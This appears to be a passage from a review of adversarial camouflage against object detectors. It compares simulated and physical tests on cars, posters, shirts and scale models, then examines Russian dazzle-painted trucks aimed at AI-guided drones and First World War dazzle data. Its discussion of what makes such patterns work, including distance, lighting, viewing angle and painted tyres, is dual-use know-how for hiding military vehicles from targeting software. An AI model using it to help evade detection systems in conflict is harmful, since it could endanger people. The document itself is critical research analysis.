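Naive camouflage lowered the detectors' scores by 27 to 33 points, even though it was not computed and left the car's shape visible. On YOLOv3, the detector ACTIVE was computed against, this drop was 43% as large as the one ACTIVE caused. On the other three detectors, it was 55% to 63% as large. Those three results are more relevant to someone who repaints a vehicle to hide it from an unknown detector, because ACTIVE was not computed against those detectors.

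Some of the computed patterns did worse than the controls. Naive camouflage beat DAS and FCA on every detector and roughly matched CAMOU, though DAS covers only part of the car. Suryanto and colleagues attribute FCA's poor result to light reflecting off the car's metallic surface, which FCA's original renderer did not model. YOLOv3's AP on the FCA car was 52.1 with that renderer and 92.3 in the more realistic simulator. The developers of a rival method made this comparison in a simulator they chose, so their ranking of the older patterns needs some caution. The strong result for naive camouflage is more credible because it makes their own method look less impressive.

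The measured benefit of optimisation depends heavily on the control. On SSD, optimisation seems to contribute 45 points against the random pattern but 26 against naive camouflage. Noise was also the weaker control on average in the tests by Wu and colleagues and by Lin and colleagues. Using only a random pattern as the control therefore tends to overstate what optimisation achieves. Comparing with the most damaging of several uncomputed patterns would be safer.

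Suryanto and colleagues also tested their pattern, ACTIVE, on different cars and with five newer detectors that it was not computed for. YOLOv7's AP was 92.5 for cars in normal paint, 85.7 with the random pattern, 69.6 with naive camouflage and 41.6 with ACTIVE. Deformable DETR, a transformer, was more sensitive to unfamiliar surfaces. Its AP fell from 83.8 in normal paint to 47.8 with the random pattern and 14.7 with ACTIVE.

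*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) provides a different kind of control. Its software edits photographs in two stages. The first stage, which doesn't involve a detector, restyles the vehicle to match either its immediate surroundings or something common in such scenes, so a car in a car park may take on the look of trees. The second stage continues the editing while lowering a detector's scores. Stopping after the first stage provides the control, since it shows the effect of restyling alone.

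On ground-level photographs, restyling alone lowered AP50 by 18 to 21 points, and both stages together lowered it by 69 to 79. Optimisation therefore accounted for at least 70% of the drop. Results varied more on aerial photographs, where restyling alone lowered AP by 6 to 45 points, depending on the detector and the style, and both stages together lowered it by 71 to 87. The largest drop from restyling came from making cars look like houses, fields, trees or grass, which lowered the AP of ViTDet, a transformer detector, from 97.8 to 52.9. This fits the argument that detectors rely more on texture in aerial views, but the same restyling lowered Faster R-CNN's AP by only 21 points.

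These figures probably overstate what optimisation could do for a real vehicle. The software creates a separate pattern for each photograph, whereas a vehicle has one coat of paint for every viewpoint. The control also differs from the others because Fang and colleagues designed the restyling to blend in, so it measures the effect of matching the background more than the effect of looking unusual.

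### Newer attacks and newer detectors

Recent studies often compare a new pattern only with older computed ones. Liang and colleagues list five such patterns as their baselines, including DAS and FCA. *VFACamou* (2026), which designs camouflage for people, reports success rates above 93% against Faster R-CNN at a confidence threshold of 0.5 and compares them with those of four earlier attacks. These comparisons can show which attack is strongest, but not how much an arbitrary covering would have achieved. As the results for naive camouflage show, a new pattern could easily beat DAS and FCA and still do no better than one that nobody computed. The simulated benchmark *PADetBench* (2024) does include a random texture alongside CAMOU, DTA and ACTIVE.

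The gap is widest for open-vocabulary detectors, which search for whatever object a user names in words. *SDDF* (2026) tests several of them on objects that blend into their surroundings. Even after extra training on such images, the largest version of YOLO-World it lists reached an AP of only 45.7. This result is for ordinary concealment, so it doesn't measure the effect of computed patterns.

Lou and colleagues' test of a simulated car on GLIP, another open-vocabulary detector, is more relevant. Their computed pattern lowered GLIP's AP by 26 points. In the *ACTIVE* comparison, naive camouflage lowered the scores of the four older detectors by 27 to 33 points. The simulations differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but without a control on GLIP, we can't rule out that an uncomputed repaint would have lowered its AP as much.

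## Tests on physical objects: prints, scale models and a full-size car

In simulation, a detector receives exactly the colours that the software computed, but on a real object the printer, the weather and the camera change them first. Di and colleagues measured how much of a pattern's effect remains on a full-size car, in what they believe is the first quantitative test of full-coverage camouflage on a real vehicle. Other researchers have tested posters, clothes and toy cars, which are cheaper to print for.

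### The wrapped Peugeot

Di and colleagues covered the bodywork of a full-size Peugeot 307 saloon with printed PVC film. They chose a matt film because reflected sunlight would have disturbed the pattern, which they had computed in earlier work against YOLOv3 for a different vehicle. To make it fit the Peugeot, they matched the doors, roof and other parts of the two vehicles, rescaled the pattern for each part separately and blended the joins. They also had to enlarge a design made for a 1:24 scale model, using software that fills in missing detail.

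The researchers parked the car facing north, south, east and west in turn. Each time, they photographed it from all sides at two distances, and they took more pictures from a roof about two storeys up. This gave 394 daytime pictures of the car with and without the film. They ran six detectors already trained on COCO on the pictures, without further training, at a confidence threshold of 0.25.

| Detector | AP50, bare | AP50, wrapped | Miss rate, bare | Miss rate, wrapped |
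|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 98.80 | 94.06 | 3.87% | 17.00% |
| YOLOv8 | 98.67 | 95.93 | 4.66% | 10.50% |
| YOLO11 | 99.04 | 97.21 | 4.39% | 7.35% |
| SSD | 99.50 | 98.50 | 14.10% | 12.70% |
| Faster R-CNN | 97.40 | 92.00 | 13.60% | 10.40% |
| RT-DETR | 99.50 | 98.43 | 0.00% | 2.50% |

The average miss rate across the six detectors rose from 6.8% to 10.1%. The film affected YOLOv5 most, but YOLOv5 still detected the car 83% of the time. AP can hardly exceed a detector's highest recall at any threshold, so an AP50 of 94 means that YOLOv5 put a correct box on the wrapped car in roughly nine out of ten pictures or more. Some of those boxes scored too low to count, so a lower threshold would have recovered some of the misses.

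Di and colleagues suggest that the film worked best on the YOLO detectors because they are related to YOLOv3, and that newer versions are more robust. They think RT-DETR resisted the film because transformers rely more on overall features than on local texture. Their simulation doesn't fit the explanation for RT-DETR, because the pattern raised RT-DETR's miss rate by 50 points there, more than it raised YOLOv5's or YOLOv8's.

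### A weaker pattern or easier pictures?

The researchers compared the car with simulations and with tests on a 1:24 scale model. The table gives miss rates in per cent.

| Detector | Simulation, bare | Simulation, covered | Model, bare | Model, covered | Car, bare | Car, covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 28.78 | 59.50 | 31.56 | 19.84 | 3.87 | 17.00 |
| YOLOv8 | 29.20 | 63.20 | 39.66 | 47.29 | 4.66 | 10.50 |
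| RT-DETR | 13.09 | 63.27 | 32.78 | 62.78 | 0.00 | 2.50 |

On YOLOv5, the pattern raised the miss rate by 31 percentage points in simulation and by 13 on the full-size car. Di and colleagues conclude that it lost about 60% of its effect between simulation and the car. They attribute the loss to refitting the pattern to another vehicle, enlarging it, printing it and outdoor light, as well as to the robustness of detectors trained on a dataset as varied as COCO.

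However, YOLOv5 missed 29% of the bare cars in simulation and only 4% in the photographs. A detector that misses so many bare cars probably scores many others just above the detection threshold, where a small reduction is enough to hide them. For example, if a pattern lowers every score by 0.30, a car that scored 0.50 drops to 0.20 and is missed, while a car that scored 0.90 drops to 0.60 and is still detected. The same pattern can therefore hide more cars in a set of pictures where the bare cars were already hard to detect.

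How much the pattern weakened depends on how one compares the rates. In relative terms, it doubled YOLOv5's miss rate in simulation and more than quadrupled it on the car. Another common measure for unequal starting rates is the odds, here the number of misses divided by the number of detections:

odds = miss rate / (1 − miss rate)

The pattern multiplied YOLOv5's odds of a miss by 3.6 in simulation and by 5.1 on the full-size car. For YOLOv8, the factors were 4.2 and 2.4, so the pattern was weaker on the car than in simulation. For RT-DETR, the factor in simulation was about 11. If it had been the same on the car, the 2.5% miss rate with the film would imply a rate of about 0.2% without it. That is less than one picture in the whole set, so finding no misses without the film is consistent with the simulated factor.

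These figures show that the pattern rarely hid this car in clear daytime pictures, but not how much less effective it was on the car than on the computer. For someone who wants to hide a car, the first result matters more.

The scale-model test adds to the doubt, because YOLOv5 missed the model less often with the pattern than without it. Its precision did fall from 97% to 45%, which means more than half of its boxes were wrong. The researchers describe the scale-model results as lying between the other two sets of results. That is true for RT-DETR but not for YOLOv5, and barely true for YOLOv8, whose miss rate rose by 8 percentage points on the model and 6 on the car.

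For the full-size car, the miss rates of SSD and Faster R-CNN fell by 1.4 and 3.2 points in the second set of photographs, taken about a week later with the film on. The film is unlikely to make a car easier to detect, so these falls give a rough idea of how much a new set of photographs can shift the result. The miss rates of RT-DETR and YOLO11 rose by 2.5 and 3.0 points, which is within that range. If the 394 pictures were split about evenly between the two sets, 2.5% is about five pictures, too few to show that the film had an effect. The stricter COCO version of AP even rose slightly with the film on YOLOv8 and RT-DETR. Only the rise in miss rate on YOLOv5, and perhaps the one on YOLOv8, stands out from this variation.

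### What the Peugeot test leaves out

Di and colleagues compared the computed film only with the bare car, not with a control wrap such as plain film or a random pattern. In simulation, Suryanto and colleagues found that repainting a car in an unoptimised pattern could lower AP by about 30 points. An arbitrary film in strong colours might therefore have raised YOLOv5's miss rate as much as the computed one did. Di and colleagues point out that wrapping a car is expensive, and a control would have meant wrapping it again. Without one, the test shows at most the film's overall effect, and it is impossible to tell how much the optimisation contributed.

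The researchers also took 200 pictures of the wrapped car between late afternoon and twilight. YOLOv5 missed the car in 7.6% of cases, Faster R-CNN in 0.5% and SSD in none. They infer that dim light weakens the pattern, because the camera no longer records its fine detail and the detector relies on the car's outline, wheels and windows. But they took no evening pictures of the bare car for comparison. Faster R-CNN and SSD had missed the bare car by day in about 14% of cases, more often than they missed the wrapped car in the evening. The evening pictures must also have been easier for these two detectors for some other reason, such as a better background or a shorter distance.

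A small drone took 26 more pictures from overhead. In the examples shown, YOLOv5 labelled the wrapped car "snowboard", Faster R-CNN labelled it "bottle", and both YOLOv9 and DETR, an earlier transformer detector, labelled it "cell phone". Di and colleagues consider the camouflage especially effective from this angle, noting that overhead pictures show mainly the roof, which the pattern covers, and hardly any of the wheels or the grille.

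That agrees with simulated tests in which patterns worked better from above. But 26 pictures is a very small sample, and the researchers report no miss rate for them and no overhead pictures of the bare car. COCO contains mostly everyday photographs, with few cars from directly above, so these detectors might have mislabeled the bare car too.

### Posters and shirts

Wu and colleagues included the controls that the Peugeot test lacks. They photographed people holding printed posters at 15 places. Seven of the ten posters carried computed patterns. The other three were plain white, a crop of the Seurat painting, and the pattern computed against YOLOv2, held upside down. They took four pictures of each poster at each place, from two distances and with the poster at two heights. Including those of people holding no poster, they took 630 pictures.

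The computed posters lowered AP and hid people more often than the controls did. The most informative control was the computed poster turned upside down, which performed poorly even though only its orientation had changed. Neither the poster's unfamiliarity nor the area it covered can explain that difference. This is the best evidence from any physical test that the effect of optimisation can survive printing and photography.

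The effect was much less reliable than in simulation, where the YOLOv2 pattern had lowered R50-FPN's AP by about 60 points. On posters, R50-FPN was the most robust detector tested, and its AP fell only slightly. The most vulnerable was FCOS, which the researchers had not used to compute any pattern. They suspect that a poster in front of the chest disrupts FCOS's estimate of how close each point lies to the centre of an object, but the control posters also covered the chest and did not fool it.

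In the second experiment, the researchers printed eight designs on shirts and photographed a person wearing them at ten places, from the front and back and at two distances. The 360 pictures included some without a patterned shirt. Sweatshirts with the YOLOv2 pattern succeeded about half the time against YOLOv2 but did not work well on other detectors. Larger versions of the pattern did better than smaller ones.

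The posters easily fooled FCOS, but it resisted the shirts. Wu and colleagues think this may be because a shirt looks more like the clothing in the training photographs than a poster does. If so, the posters worked partly because they were unusual objects in an unusual place, an advantage that clothing lacks. They did not print a shirt with a pattern that was not computed to fool a detector, which would have helped to test the idea.

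The researchers computed one pattern while bending it at random in simulation, to prepare it for folds in cloth. Unexpectedly, it did worse than the ordinary YOLOv2 pattern on both posters and shirts. The researchers believe the extra distortion made the optimisation too difficult, so the pattern was weaker from the start.

### Scale models and drone footage

Lou and colleagues printed their R-PGA pattern and five earlier ones on stickers for a 1:24 model of an Audi Q5. They took about 1,200 pictures per pattern, from all sides and from 30 and 60 degrees above the horizontal, in strong, normal and low light. They tested only one detector, YOLOv3, which they had also used to compute R-PGA. The table gives YOLOv3's AP50, on a scale from 0 to 100, in simulation and on the model car. GCAC is Liang and colleagues' method for reconciling conflicting views of a vehicle, and GRAC and RAUCA-E2E are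 two other methods from 2025.

| Pattern | Simulation | Model, average | Strong light | Normal light | Low light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5 | 91.3 | 90.9 | 91.3 | 91.7 |
| DTA | 34.6 | 83.3 | 78.7 | 80.4 | 90.7 |
| GRAC | 15.2 | 62.7 | 61.4 | 45.0 | 81.6 |
| GCAC | 12.1 | 56.2 | 63.5 | 23.5 | 81.5 |
| RAUCA-E2E | 11.2 | 34.5 | 36.1 | 22.1 | 45.3 |
| ACTIVE | 19.3 | 32.8 | 34.7 | 24.3 | 39.6 |
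| R-PGA | 2.3 | 28.4 | 30.3 | 18.5 | 36.4 |

R-PGA cut YOLOv3's AP on the scale model by 63 points to 28.4, a far larger drop than the film caused on the Peugeot. In simulation it cut AP by only 50 points, but this left almost nothing, because the bare car's AP was only 52.5 when averaged over darkness, fog and distances of up to 20 metres. As with the Peugeot, the unequal starting points make it hard to say how much effectiveness the pattern lost between simulation and the physical object.

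GCAC beat ACTIVE in simulation, but ACTIVE did much better than GCAC on the scale model. A ranking from simulation is therefore a poor guide to which pattern to print.

This test also had no plain or random sticker, but the weaker patterns can partly stand in for one. DTA looked unusual, covered the model and went through the same printer, yet it lowered AP by only 8 points. A strange surface alone was therefore not enough to make YOLOv3 miss this model, and most of R-PGA's effect probably came from its particular design. This comparison is lenient to R-PGA, because in simulation some patterns that were not computed reduced detection more than the weakest computed ones.

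In *PhyCamo* (2025), Zhang, Chen and colleagues used an even smaller toy, a 1:64 Audi about 7 centimetres long. They wrapped it in patterns computed against YOLOv3. Their own pattern had a success rate of 96.7% against YOLOv3 in simulation and 75.2% on the toy. The rate also fell from simulation to toy on two detectors that they had not attacked directly, from 77.6% to 68.5% on YOLOv5 and from 77.8% to 75.1% on Faster R-CNN. It rose from 69.1% to 80.1% on Mask R-CNN, a relative of Faster R-CNN.

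That rise suggests that Mask R-CNN had trouble recognising such a small toy whatever its colours. Zhang and colleagues give no rate for the bare toy, so the weakest pattern in their comparison, DAS, has to serve as a rough baseline. It "succeeded" in 49.3% of cases on Mask R-CNN but only 10.4% on YOLOv5. The gap between the two patterns, 31 points on Mask R-CNN and 58 on YOLOv5, is a safer measure than the raw rates. Zhang and colleagues don't report the number of pictures, and the average physical success rates in their text, 90.3% and 80.7%, don't match their table.

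The test in *VFACamou* comes closest to military use. One person wore a printed long-sleeved shirt and trousers while a drone filmed from changing angles and distances. The researchers ran five detectors on the footage and counted every frame without a detected person as a success. In simulation, the pattern succeeded 93.0% of the time against Faster R-CNN, the detector they had used to compute it, and 40.3% against YOLOv3. They conclude from a chart of the drone results that the pattern also works well outdoors.

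The chart has no baseline, because the drone did not film the same person in ordinary clothes. A detector will miss many people who are small in the frame or partly turned away, and this method counts all such misses as effects of the pattern. The paper also doesn't give the number of frames, though that number would mean little on its own because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical.

The next table compares the six tests. None of them used a detector trained on the pattern, though Zhang and colleagues say that such training can make detectors more robust.

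| Object and size | Pictures | Detectors | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peugeot 307, full size | 394 by day, 200 in the evening, 26 from a drone | Six by day, none of them used to compute the pattern | Close and far | Daytime miss rate up 13 points on YOLOv5; between 3 down and 6 up on the others |
| Posters held by people | 630 | YOLOv2, R50-FPN, FCOS and others | Two distances | Better than controls; little effect on R50-FPN |
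| Printed shirts | 360 | As for the posters | Two distances | About 50% success on YOLOv2, poor transfer |
| Shirt and trousers on one person | Drone video, number of frames not given | Faster R-CNN and four others | Varied | Success rates charted, no comparison with ordinary clothes |
| Audi Q5 model, 1:24 | About 1,200 per pattern | YOLOv3, used to compute the pattern | 20–50 cm | AP50 down from 91.3 to 28.4 |
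| Audi model, 1:64 | Not given | YOLOv3 and three others | Varied | 69–80% success, no rate for the bare toy |

The larger effects on vehicles were measured on toys, mostly with detectors that the designers could attack directly. The effect on the full-size Peugeot was small, but the car carried a reused pattern and faced detectors that the pattern wasn't designed against. Nobody has yet shown that a well-fitted pattern works on a real car, but these results don't prove that one would fail, because the tests also differ in size, fit and viewing angle.

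### What happens between the computer and the camera

**Printing.** Inks cannot reproduce every colour a screen can show, so Di and colleagues checked how far each colour in their design was from the nearest printable colour. They did not test the refitted design on a simulated Peugeot before printing it. That test would have shown how much of the loss came from refitting and how much from printing and photography. Some patterns fail even before printing, as FCA did in the more realistic simulator that Suryanto and colleagues used.

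Wu and colleagues used what they called paper dolls to look for the main reason patches work less well physically than in simulation. They printed 20 photographs of people, laid printed patches on them and photographed the result. A paper doll has no folds and does not move, so if cloth or posture were the main problem, the patches should have worked nearly as well as in simulation. They did only slightly better than the posters. The printouts looked faithful, so the researchers blame the camera, which divides the scene into pixels, adjusts the picture automatically and compresses the file. They also mention that the artificial edge around a digitally pasted patch may help it in simulation, and this experiment doesn't rule that out.

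**Distance.** Each pixel records the average colour of a small area, and that area grows as the camera moves away, so fine patterns blur at shorter distances than coarse ones. If a camera has a 60-degree field of view and its pictures are shrunk to 640 pixels across for the detector, a 4.5-metre car at 10 metres is about 250 pixels long, and a 10-centimetre spot of colour on it is five or six pixels wide. At 100 metres, the car is 25 pixels long and the spot is about half a pixel wide, so its colour blends with the colours around it.

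Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their pattern does not work when distance blurs it, and Zheng and colleagues also found in their patch-defence benchmark that attacks weaken with distance. Computing a pattern at several sizes helps, and in the simulations for *VFACamou* it raised the success rate from 59% to 93%. Distance also makes the uncovered object harder to detect, so a high miss rate from far away is weak evidence that the pattern works unless the same object is also photographed uncovered from that distance.

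The tests on scale models don't show whether the camouflage works at long range. At a scale of 1:24, the 20 to 50 centimetres between the camera and the model Audi correspond to about 5 to 12 metres for a real car, much closer than most surveillance drones would fly.

A camera records the colour of a surface multiplied by the colour and strength of the light falling on it. Direct sun adds bright reflections and hard shadows to the pattern. Dim light makes the picture noisy, and the camera's noise reduction can smooth away detail. Lou and colleagues' figures are better evidence of the effect of light than the evening pictures of the Peugeot, because YOLOv3 found the bare model equally well in all three kinds of light. All six patterns were weakest in low light, and five were strongest in normal light. For GCAC, AP rose from 23.5 in normal light to 81.5 in low light, so the pattern lost most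 of its effect.

A flat panel looks narrower from the side, which squeezes the pattern on it. Turned 60 degrees away from the camera, the panel appears half as wide, and at 80 degrees about a sixth as wide. The camera's height also determines which panels are visible. Lou and colleagues photographed their model only from 30 and 60 degrees above the horizontal, so they left out the ground-level views from which simulated patterns had worked worst. Di and colleagues took many of their pictures from the ground, which could account for part of the difference between the two results. *VFACamou* computed its clothing patterns for cameras between 2 and 18 degrees above the horizontal, which suits a distant drone better than one directly overhead.

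The parts of the car that the film leaves uncovered matter most at low angles. Di and colleagues report that when detectors mislabeled the Peugeot from the ground, they sometimes chose a related class such as "truck" or "bus", whereas the wrong labels from overhead had nothing to do with vehicles. The film's designer can do little about the uncovered parts, because the windows and headlights must stay clear for the car to be driven.

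## Patterns in use: painted trucks, patterned shirts and wartime records

Soldiers and activists already use patterns meant to defeat detectors. Outside tests, there is rarely a vehicle without the pattern for comparison, and outsiders seldom see the detector's output. The evidence is therefore limited to photographs, loss counts and expert opinion, mostly about the striped trucks in Russian-held Ukraine.

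### What the photographs show

One of the earliest dated pictures, posted on 29 May 2026 and reproduced in Libertad Digital's *Rusia resucita un truco de la I Guerra Mundial* (2026), shows a KamAZ military truck painted in a "zebra" pattern. According to the caption, the paint is reportedly meant to confuse the Hornet, an American-made attack drone.

In *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, Newdick (2026) distinguished at least two designs on KamAZ and Ural trucks from pictures available by 1 June. One has broad, mostly straight stripes and the other a swirling, leaf-like pattern. Both cover most of the truck's exterior, including the wheels and tyres. Newdick could not tell whether the painters had put white paint over black or directly onto the usual dark green.

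The pictures don't show that anyone switched from stripes to swirls because drones had learned to recognise the stripes. RFE/RL treated the swirls as a possible next step, but both designs were in circulation within about three days of that early post, and the date of a post doesn't show when a vehicle was painted. Two workshops may have chosen different designs.

Painting the tyres may matter more than choosing stripes or swirls. In the tests on cars, the film left the wheels uncovered, and researchers attributed some of the detections to the uncovered parts. The Russian painters covered the tyres, though the truck's outline is still visible.

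The zebra camouflage on Russian trucks in Ukraine is probably meant to complicate drone targeting, but this is an inference by bloggers on both sides and outside analysts. James Patton Rogers, a drone specialist at Cornell University, told France 24 that this was "almost certainly" the aim, in a report reprinted by Modern Ghana as *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026).

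### Where a detector comes into a drone attack

Hornet drones target trucks on roads 30 to 180 kilometres behind the front, according to Lrytas' *Kariniai sunkvežimiai virsta „zebrais“* (2026), a Lithuanian summary of reporting by *The Telegraph*. Their software was reportedly trained on thousands of hours of video of Russian equipment. According to RFE/RL, the operator selects an object, which the software may have flagged, and the drone then flies into it on its own.

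Paint could interfere with the flagging, but it is less likely to work later, once a person has chosen the truck and the software only has to keep following it. Newdick also presumes that the painters want to avoid detection while the drone is still searching.

If the software fails to flag a truck, the miss matters less when a person is watching the video closely. An operator following a single drone can see the truck without help. RFE/RL notes that the Hornet's design could let one person oversee several drones, and that person would depend much more on the software to find targets. Even then, the drone captures many images of the truck as it approaches, and one good detection may be enough.

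### The case for an effect

Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks the paint may work better than many people expect. "Dazzle paint pushes the vehicles 'out of distribution'," he told RFE/RL, meaning that they no longer look like the training images. In July he repeated the argument to *The Economist*, saying that striped trucks are unlikely to be in the training data, so an AI system "may not realize what it is looking at" (quoted in UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine*, 2026).

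Geert De Cubber, who works on autonomous systems at Belgium's Military Academy, makes a similar argument. A detector may have learned to recognize Russian trucks partly by their forest green paint and the "Z" that Russian forces put on their vehicles. He told RFE/RL that if the dazzle patterns are missing from the drone's database, they "would certainly have an effect on the performance of the detector".

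De Cubber adds that developers have to keep military detectors narrow, so that a detector trained on military buses does not apply that label to school buses. This could make unfamiliar paint more effective against a drone's detector than against the detectors in most published tests, which learned the class "truck" from everyday photographs of trucks in many colours. A detector trained mostly on green army trucks is more likely to rely on green.

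Both experts were predicting from how detectors learn, and neither described a test of the paint. Their prediction agrees with the simulations, in which AP fell by about 30 points when cars were repainted in a pattern that wasn't computed to fool a detector. "An effect on the performance" could mean anything from slightly lower scores to a truck that the drone never reports. The prediction also depends on the contents of the database, which Ukraine has not published.

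### The case against

Humphreys expects the paint to work only for a short time. He says the developers would need thousands of images of dazzle-painted vehicles to retrain the detector, after which the Russians could change the paint and start the cycle again. Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University also expects Ukraine to be able to update its software once it has encountered enough painted trucks. Newdick suggests that developers could even train a drone to look for the patterns, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares in Canada, warns that a detector trained too heavily on stripes might flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building.

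Thermal cameras record heat from a truck's engine and body, so the colour of its paint makes little difference to them, whether or not the detector has been retrained. Marijan says that Ukrainian drones reportedly carry both thermal and ordinary cameras, and that the paint would offer very little protection if the drones rely mainly on the thermal camera to detect targets. Fast Company (2026) calls a painted truck "thermally identical to any other", a slight overstatement, because dark paint warms up more in the sun than white paint. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, also says that some paints reduce a vehicle's heat signature. Nobody has said what kind of paint is on these trucks.

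Black and white stripes stand out against fields and roads, so the paint makes the truck easier to spot for people watching the video. Newdick concludes that it is useful only where no Ukrainian is likely to see the truck, even through a drone's camera. Ukrainian drone operators have dismissed the paint as a visual trick with no real influence on the fighting, according to *„Zebry“ na fronte* (2026), from the Slovak news channel ta3. However, they have an obvious interest in belittling it, and they can judge only the trucks they saw. If the software failed to flag a truck and nobody was looking, no operator would know.

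Some Russian bloggers were just as sceptical. Charter 97's *Российские военные начали перекрашивать военную технику «под зебру»* (2026) collects several of their comments. One channel thought the paint was unlikely to affect modern algorithms but said only practice would show whether it did. Another, "Two Majors", joked that the paint might help a KamAZ travelling in a herd of zebras. It also reported that three AI chatbots, Perplexity, Gemini and Grok, easily recognised the truck in a picture and identified it as camouflaged, which is the nearest thing to a public test.

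That result shows that a photograph of a painted truck still contains enough information to identify the truck, but it is weak evidence that a drone could do so. The chatbots run on large general-purpose models trained on a wide variety of pictures, and someone had already chosen the picture and asked about it. A drone's detector has to find the truck in moving video, often when it is small in the frame. "Two Majors" believes the Hornet would also find it, but did not test one.

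Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology initiative, is closer to the software. Its spokesman told RFE/RL that Russia keeps trying new camouflage and that Ukraine is "continuously adapting too", but he declined to give details. He would probably have said the same whether or not the stripes had caused serious trouble. He also said that a human always authorises a strike, but authorisation comes after the search, so this doesn't settle whether paint can keep a truck from coming to the operator's attention.

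### What has come out since June

By early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of the truck paint on an open detector such as YOLO, or a count of painted trucks hit and missed. Existing counts cover truck losses in general. Lrytas reports that Tochnyi, a group that analyses public footage, located 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May. According to Charter 97, another project counted more than 60 trucks burned on two highways over three weeks of the same month. Neither count separates painted from unpainted trucks, and nearly all of the period they cover falls before the first pictures of the paint.

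Footage of individual strikes adds little evidence about whether the paint works. *Kamikaze drone flies along road and attacks enemy truck head-on*, from the Ukrainian outlet Censor.net, describes a video of a Hornet drone hitting the cab of a military Ural truck, but does not mention the truck's paint. Even if the truck had been striped, the video would show only that the paint does not always save a truck, not whether software or a person had found this one. Strike footage also leaves out the trucks that drones overlook.

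The paint jobs have kept changing. Shortly before autumn, Petro Andriushchenko, an adviser to the mayor of Mariupol, noticed military trucks painted orange instead of the blue he was used to. He suggested this was done either to confuse drones or because blue paint was short. TSN's *Россияне начали красить военные грузовики в другой цвет* found no confirmation of the drone explanation.

In northern Crimea, someone disguised a military Ural as a civilian dump truck, with a blue cab, an orange body, extra welded parts and a driver in civilian clothes. Only the black number plate gave it away, according to the trade publication Defense Express, which UNIAN's *И "зебра" не помогает* summarises. The disguise makes the truck resemble vehicles that both the software and the operator are supposed to leave alone, whereas dazzle paint makes a truck look like nothing in the training data. The disguise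 therefore also works on people, and thermal cameras are less help against it. Defense Express points out that this tactic breaks international humanitarian law and endangers real civilian drivers.

Similar paint has appeared on ships. UNIAN's *Росія почала наносити на судна "безглуздий" деформуючий камуфляж* reports that a Russian cargo vessel in dazzle colours appeared in an Istanbul port. Small warships of the Baltic Fleet now carry zebra stripes or painted house fronts, but nobody has verified the effect in combat, according to Centrum.cz's *Ruská Baltská flotila maskuje lodě jako „domy s okny“* (2026). Russian troops have also placed dummy soldiers along roads, and UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* (2026) says there is no reliable data on the results.

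The spread of such measures shows that some commanders think they are worth the cost of the paint. Because the threat is great and paint is cheap, they might think so even if they believed the chance of success was small.

### What the First World War figures can and cannot show

Even a careful count of painted and unpainted trucks could mislead, as the records of the first dazzle paint show. The British artist Norman Wilkinson devised it in 1917 to make German submarine commanders misjudge a ship's course and distance, so that their torpedoes would miss. Fast Company gives these figures from a 1918 British Admiralty analysis.

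| | Dazzle-painted ships | Unpainted ships |
|---|---|---|
| Sailings in which a submarine attacked | 1.47% | 1.12% |
| Torpedoed ships that sank | 43% | 54% |
| Torpedoed ships hit amidships | 41% | 52% |

Paint looks harmful on the first line and protective on the second, but it may have been neither. The navy did not paint ships at random, so the comparison could be confounded by differences between the two groups in size, speed, route or escort, any of which could affect both how often submarines attacked and how well a ship survived.

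In an invented example, paint has no effect. Submarines attack large ships in 1.6% of sailings and small ones in 1.0%, and every attack hits. A hit sinks 40% of large ships and 60% of small ones. The painted and unpainted fleets differ only in their mix of ship sizes, with large ships making 80% of the painted sailings and 20% of the unpainted ones.

| Invented fleet | Sailings | Attacked | Sunk |
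|---|---|---|---|
| Painted, large | 8,000 | 128 | 51 |
| Painted, small | 2,000 | 20 | 12 |
| **Painted, all** | 10,000 | 148 (1.48%) | 63 (43% of those hit) |
| Unpainted, large | 2,000 | 32 | 13 |
| Unpainted, small | 8,000 | 80 | 48 |
| **Unpainted, all** | 10,000 | 112 (1.12%) | 61 (54% of those hit) |

Both of the Admiralty's differences can appear almost exactly even when the paint has no effect. The effects of paint and ship size therefore can't be separated using the totals, though this doesn't prove that size was the real reason. To separate them, an analyst would have to compare painted and unpainted ships of the same size, on the same routes and in the same months.

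The figures also omit the share of attacks that missed, which matters most for Wilkinson's idea. A ship that escaped because the submarine commander aimed badly counts as attacked but is left out of the second and third lines, which cover only ships that were hit. If the same share of attacks hit both groups, the real percentages imply nearly equal losses per sailing, since 1.47% × 43% is 0.63% and 1.12% × 54% is 0.60%. If paint made more torpedoes miss, the painted ships did better than that. The lower share of hits amidships is consistent with commanders aiming less well, but differences in speed or length between the two groups could also have moved the point of impact.

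Fast Company finds a "cleaner signal" in American data. Between March and November 1918, 78 unpainted and 18 painted American merchant ships of more than 2,500 tons sank. This comparison is weaker than the British one because it omits the number of sailings. Painted ships account for 19% of the 96 losses, so if they also made 19% of the sailings, the paint made no difference.

Counts of Russian trucks would raise the same difficulties. Commanders may paint the trucks that use the most dangerous roads, which would make the paint look harmful. They may also tell drivers of painted trucks to travel at night, which would make the protection from darkness look like an effect of the paint. A raw loss rate would also combine the paint's effects on detectors and on human operators, which probably work in opposite directions.

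The naval record is not direct evidence for or against patterns meant to fool detectors. Wilkinson wanted dazzle to spoil a person's estimate of course and distance, while the truck painters want software to fail to recognise a truck, and a pattern could do one without the other. This difference weakens one reason UNIAN gives for doubting the trucks, which is Defense Express's argument that dazzle made sense only for large ships at long range.

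### Tyres on bombers

Earlier, in August 2023, satellite pictures showed car tyres laid over the wings and fuselages of Tu-95 bombers at Russia's Engels-2 air base. *The War Zone*, the publication Newdick writes for, suggested that the tyres were there to confuse missiles and drones that steer by image matching, which compares the camera's view with stored pictures of the target.

A year later, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, called the tyres a "classic unclassified example" in a panel discussion on AI. She said that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane".

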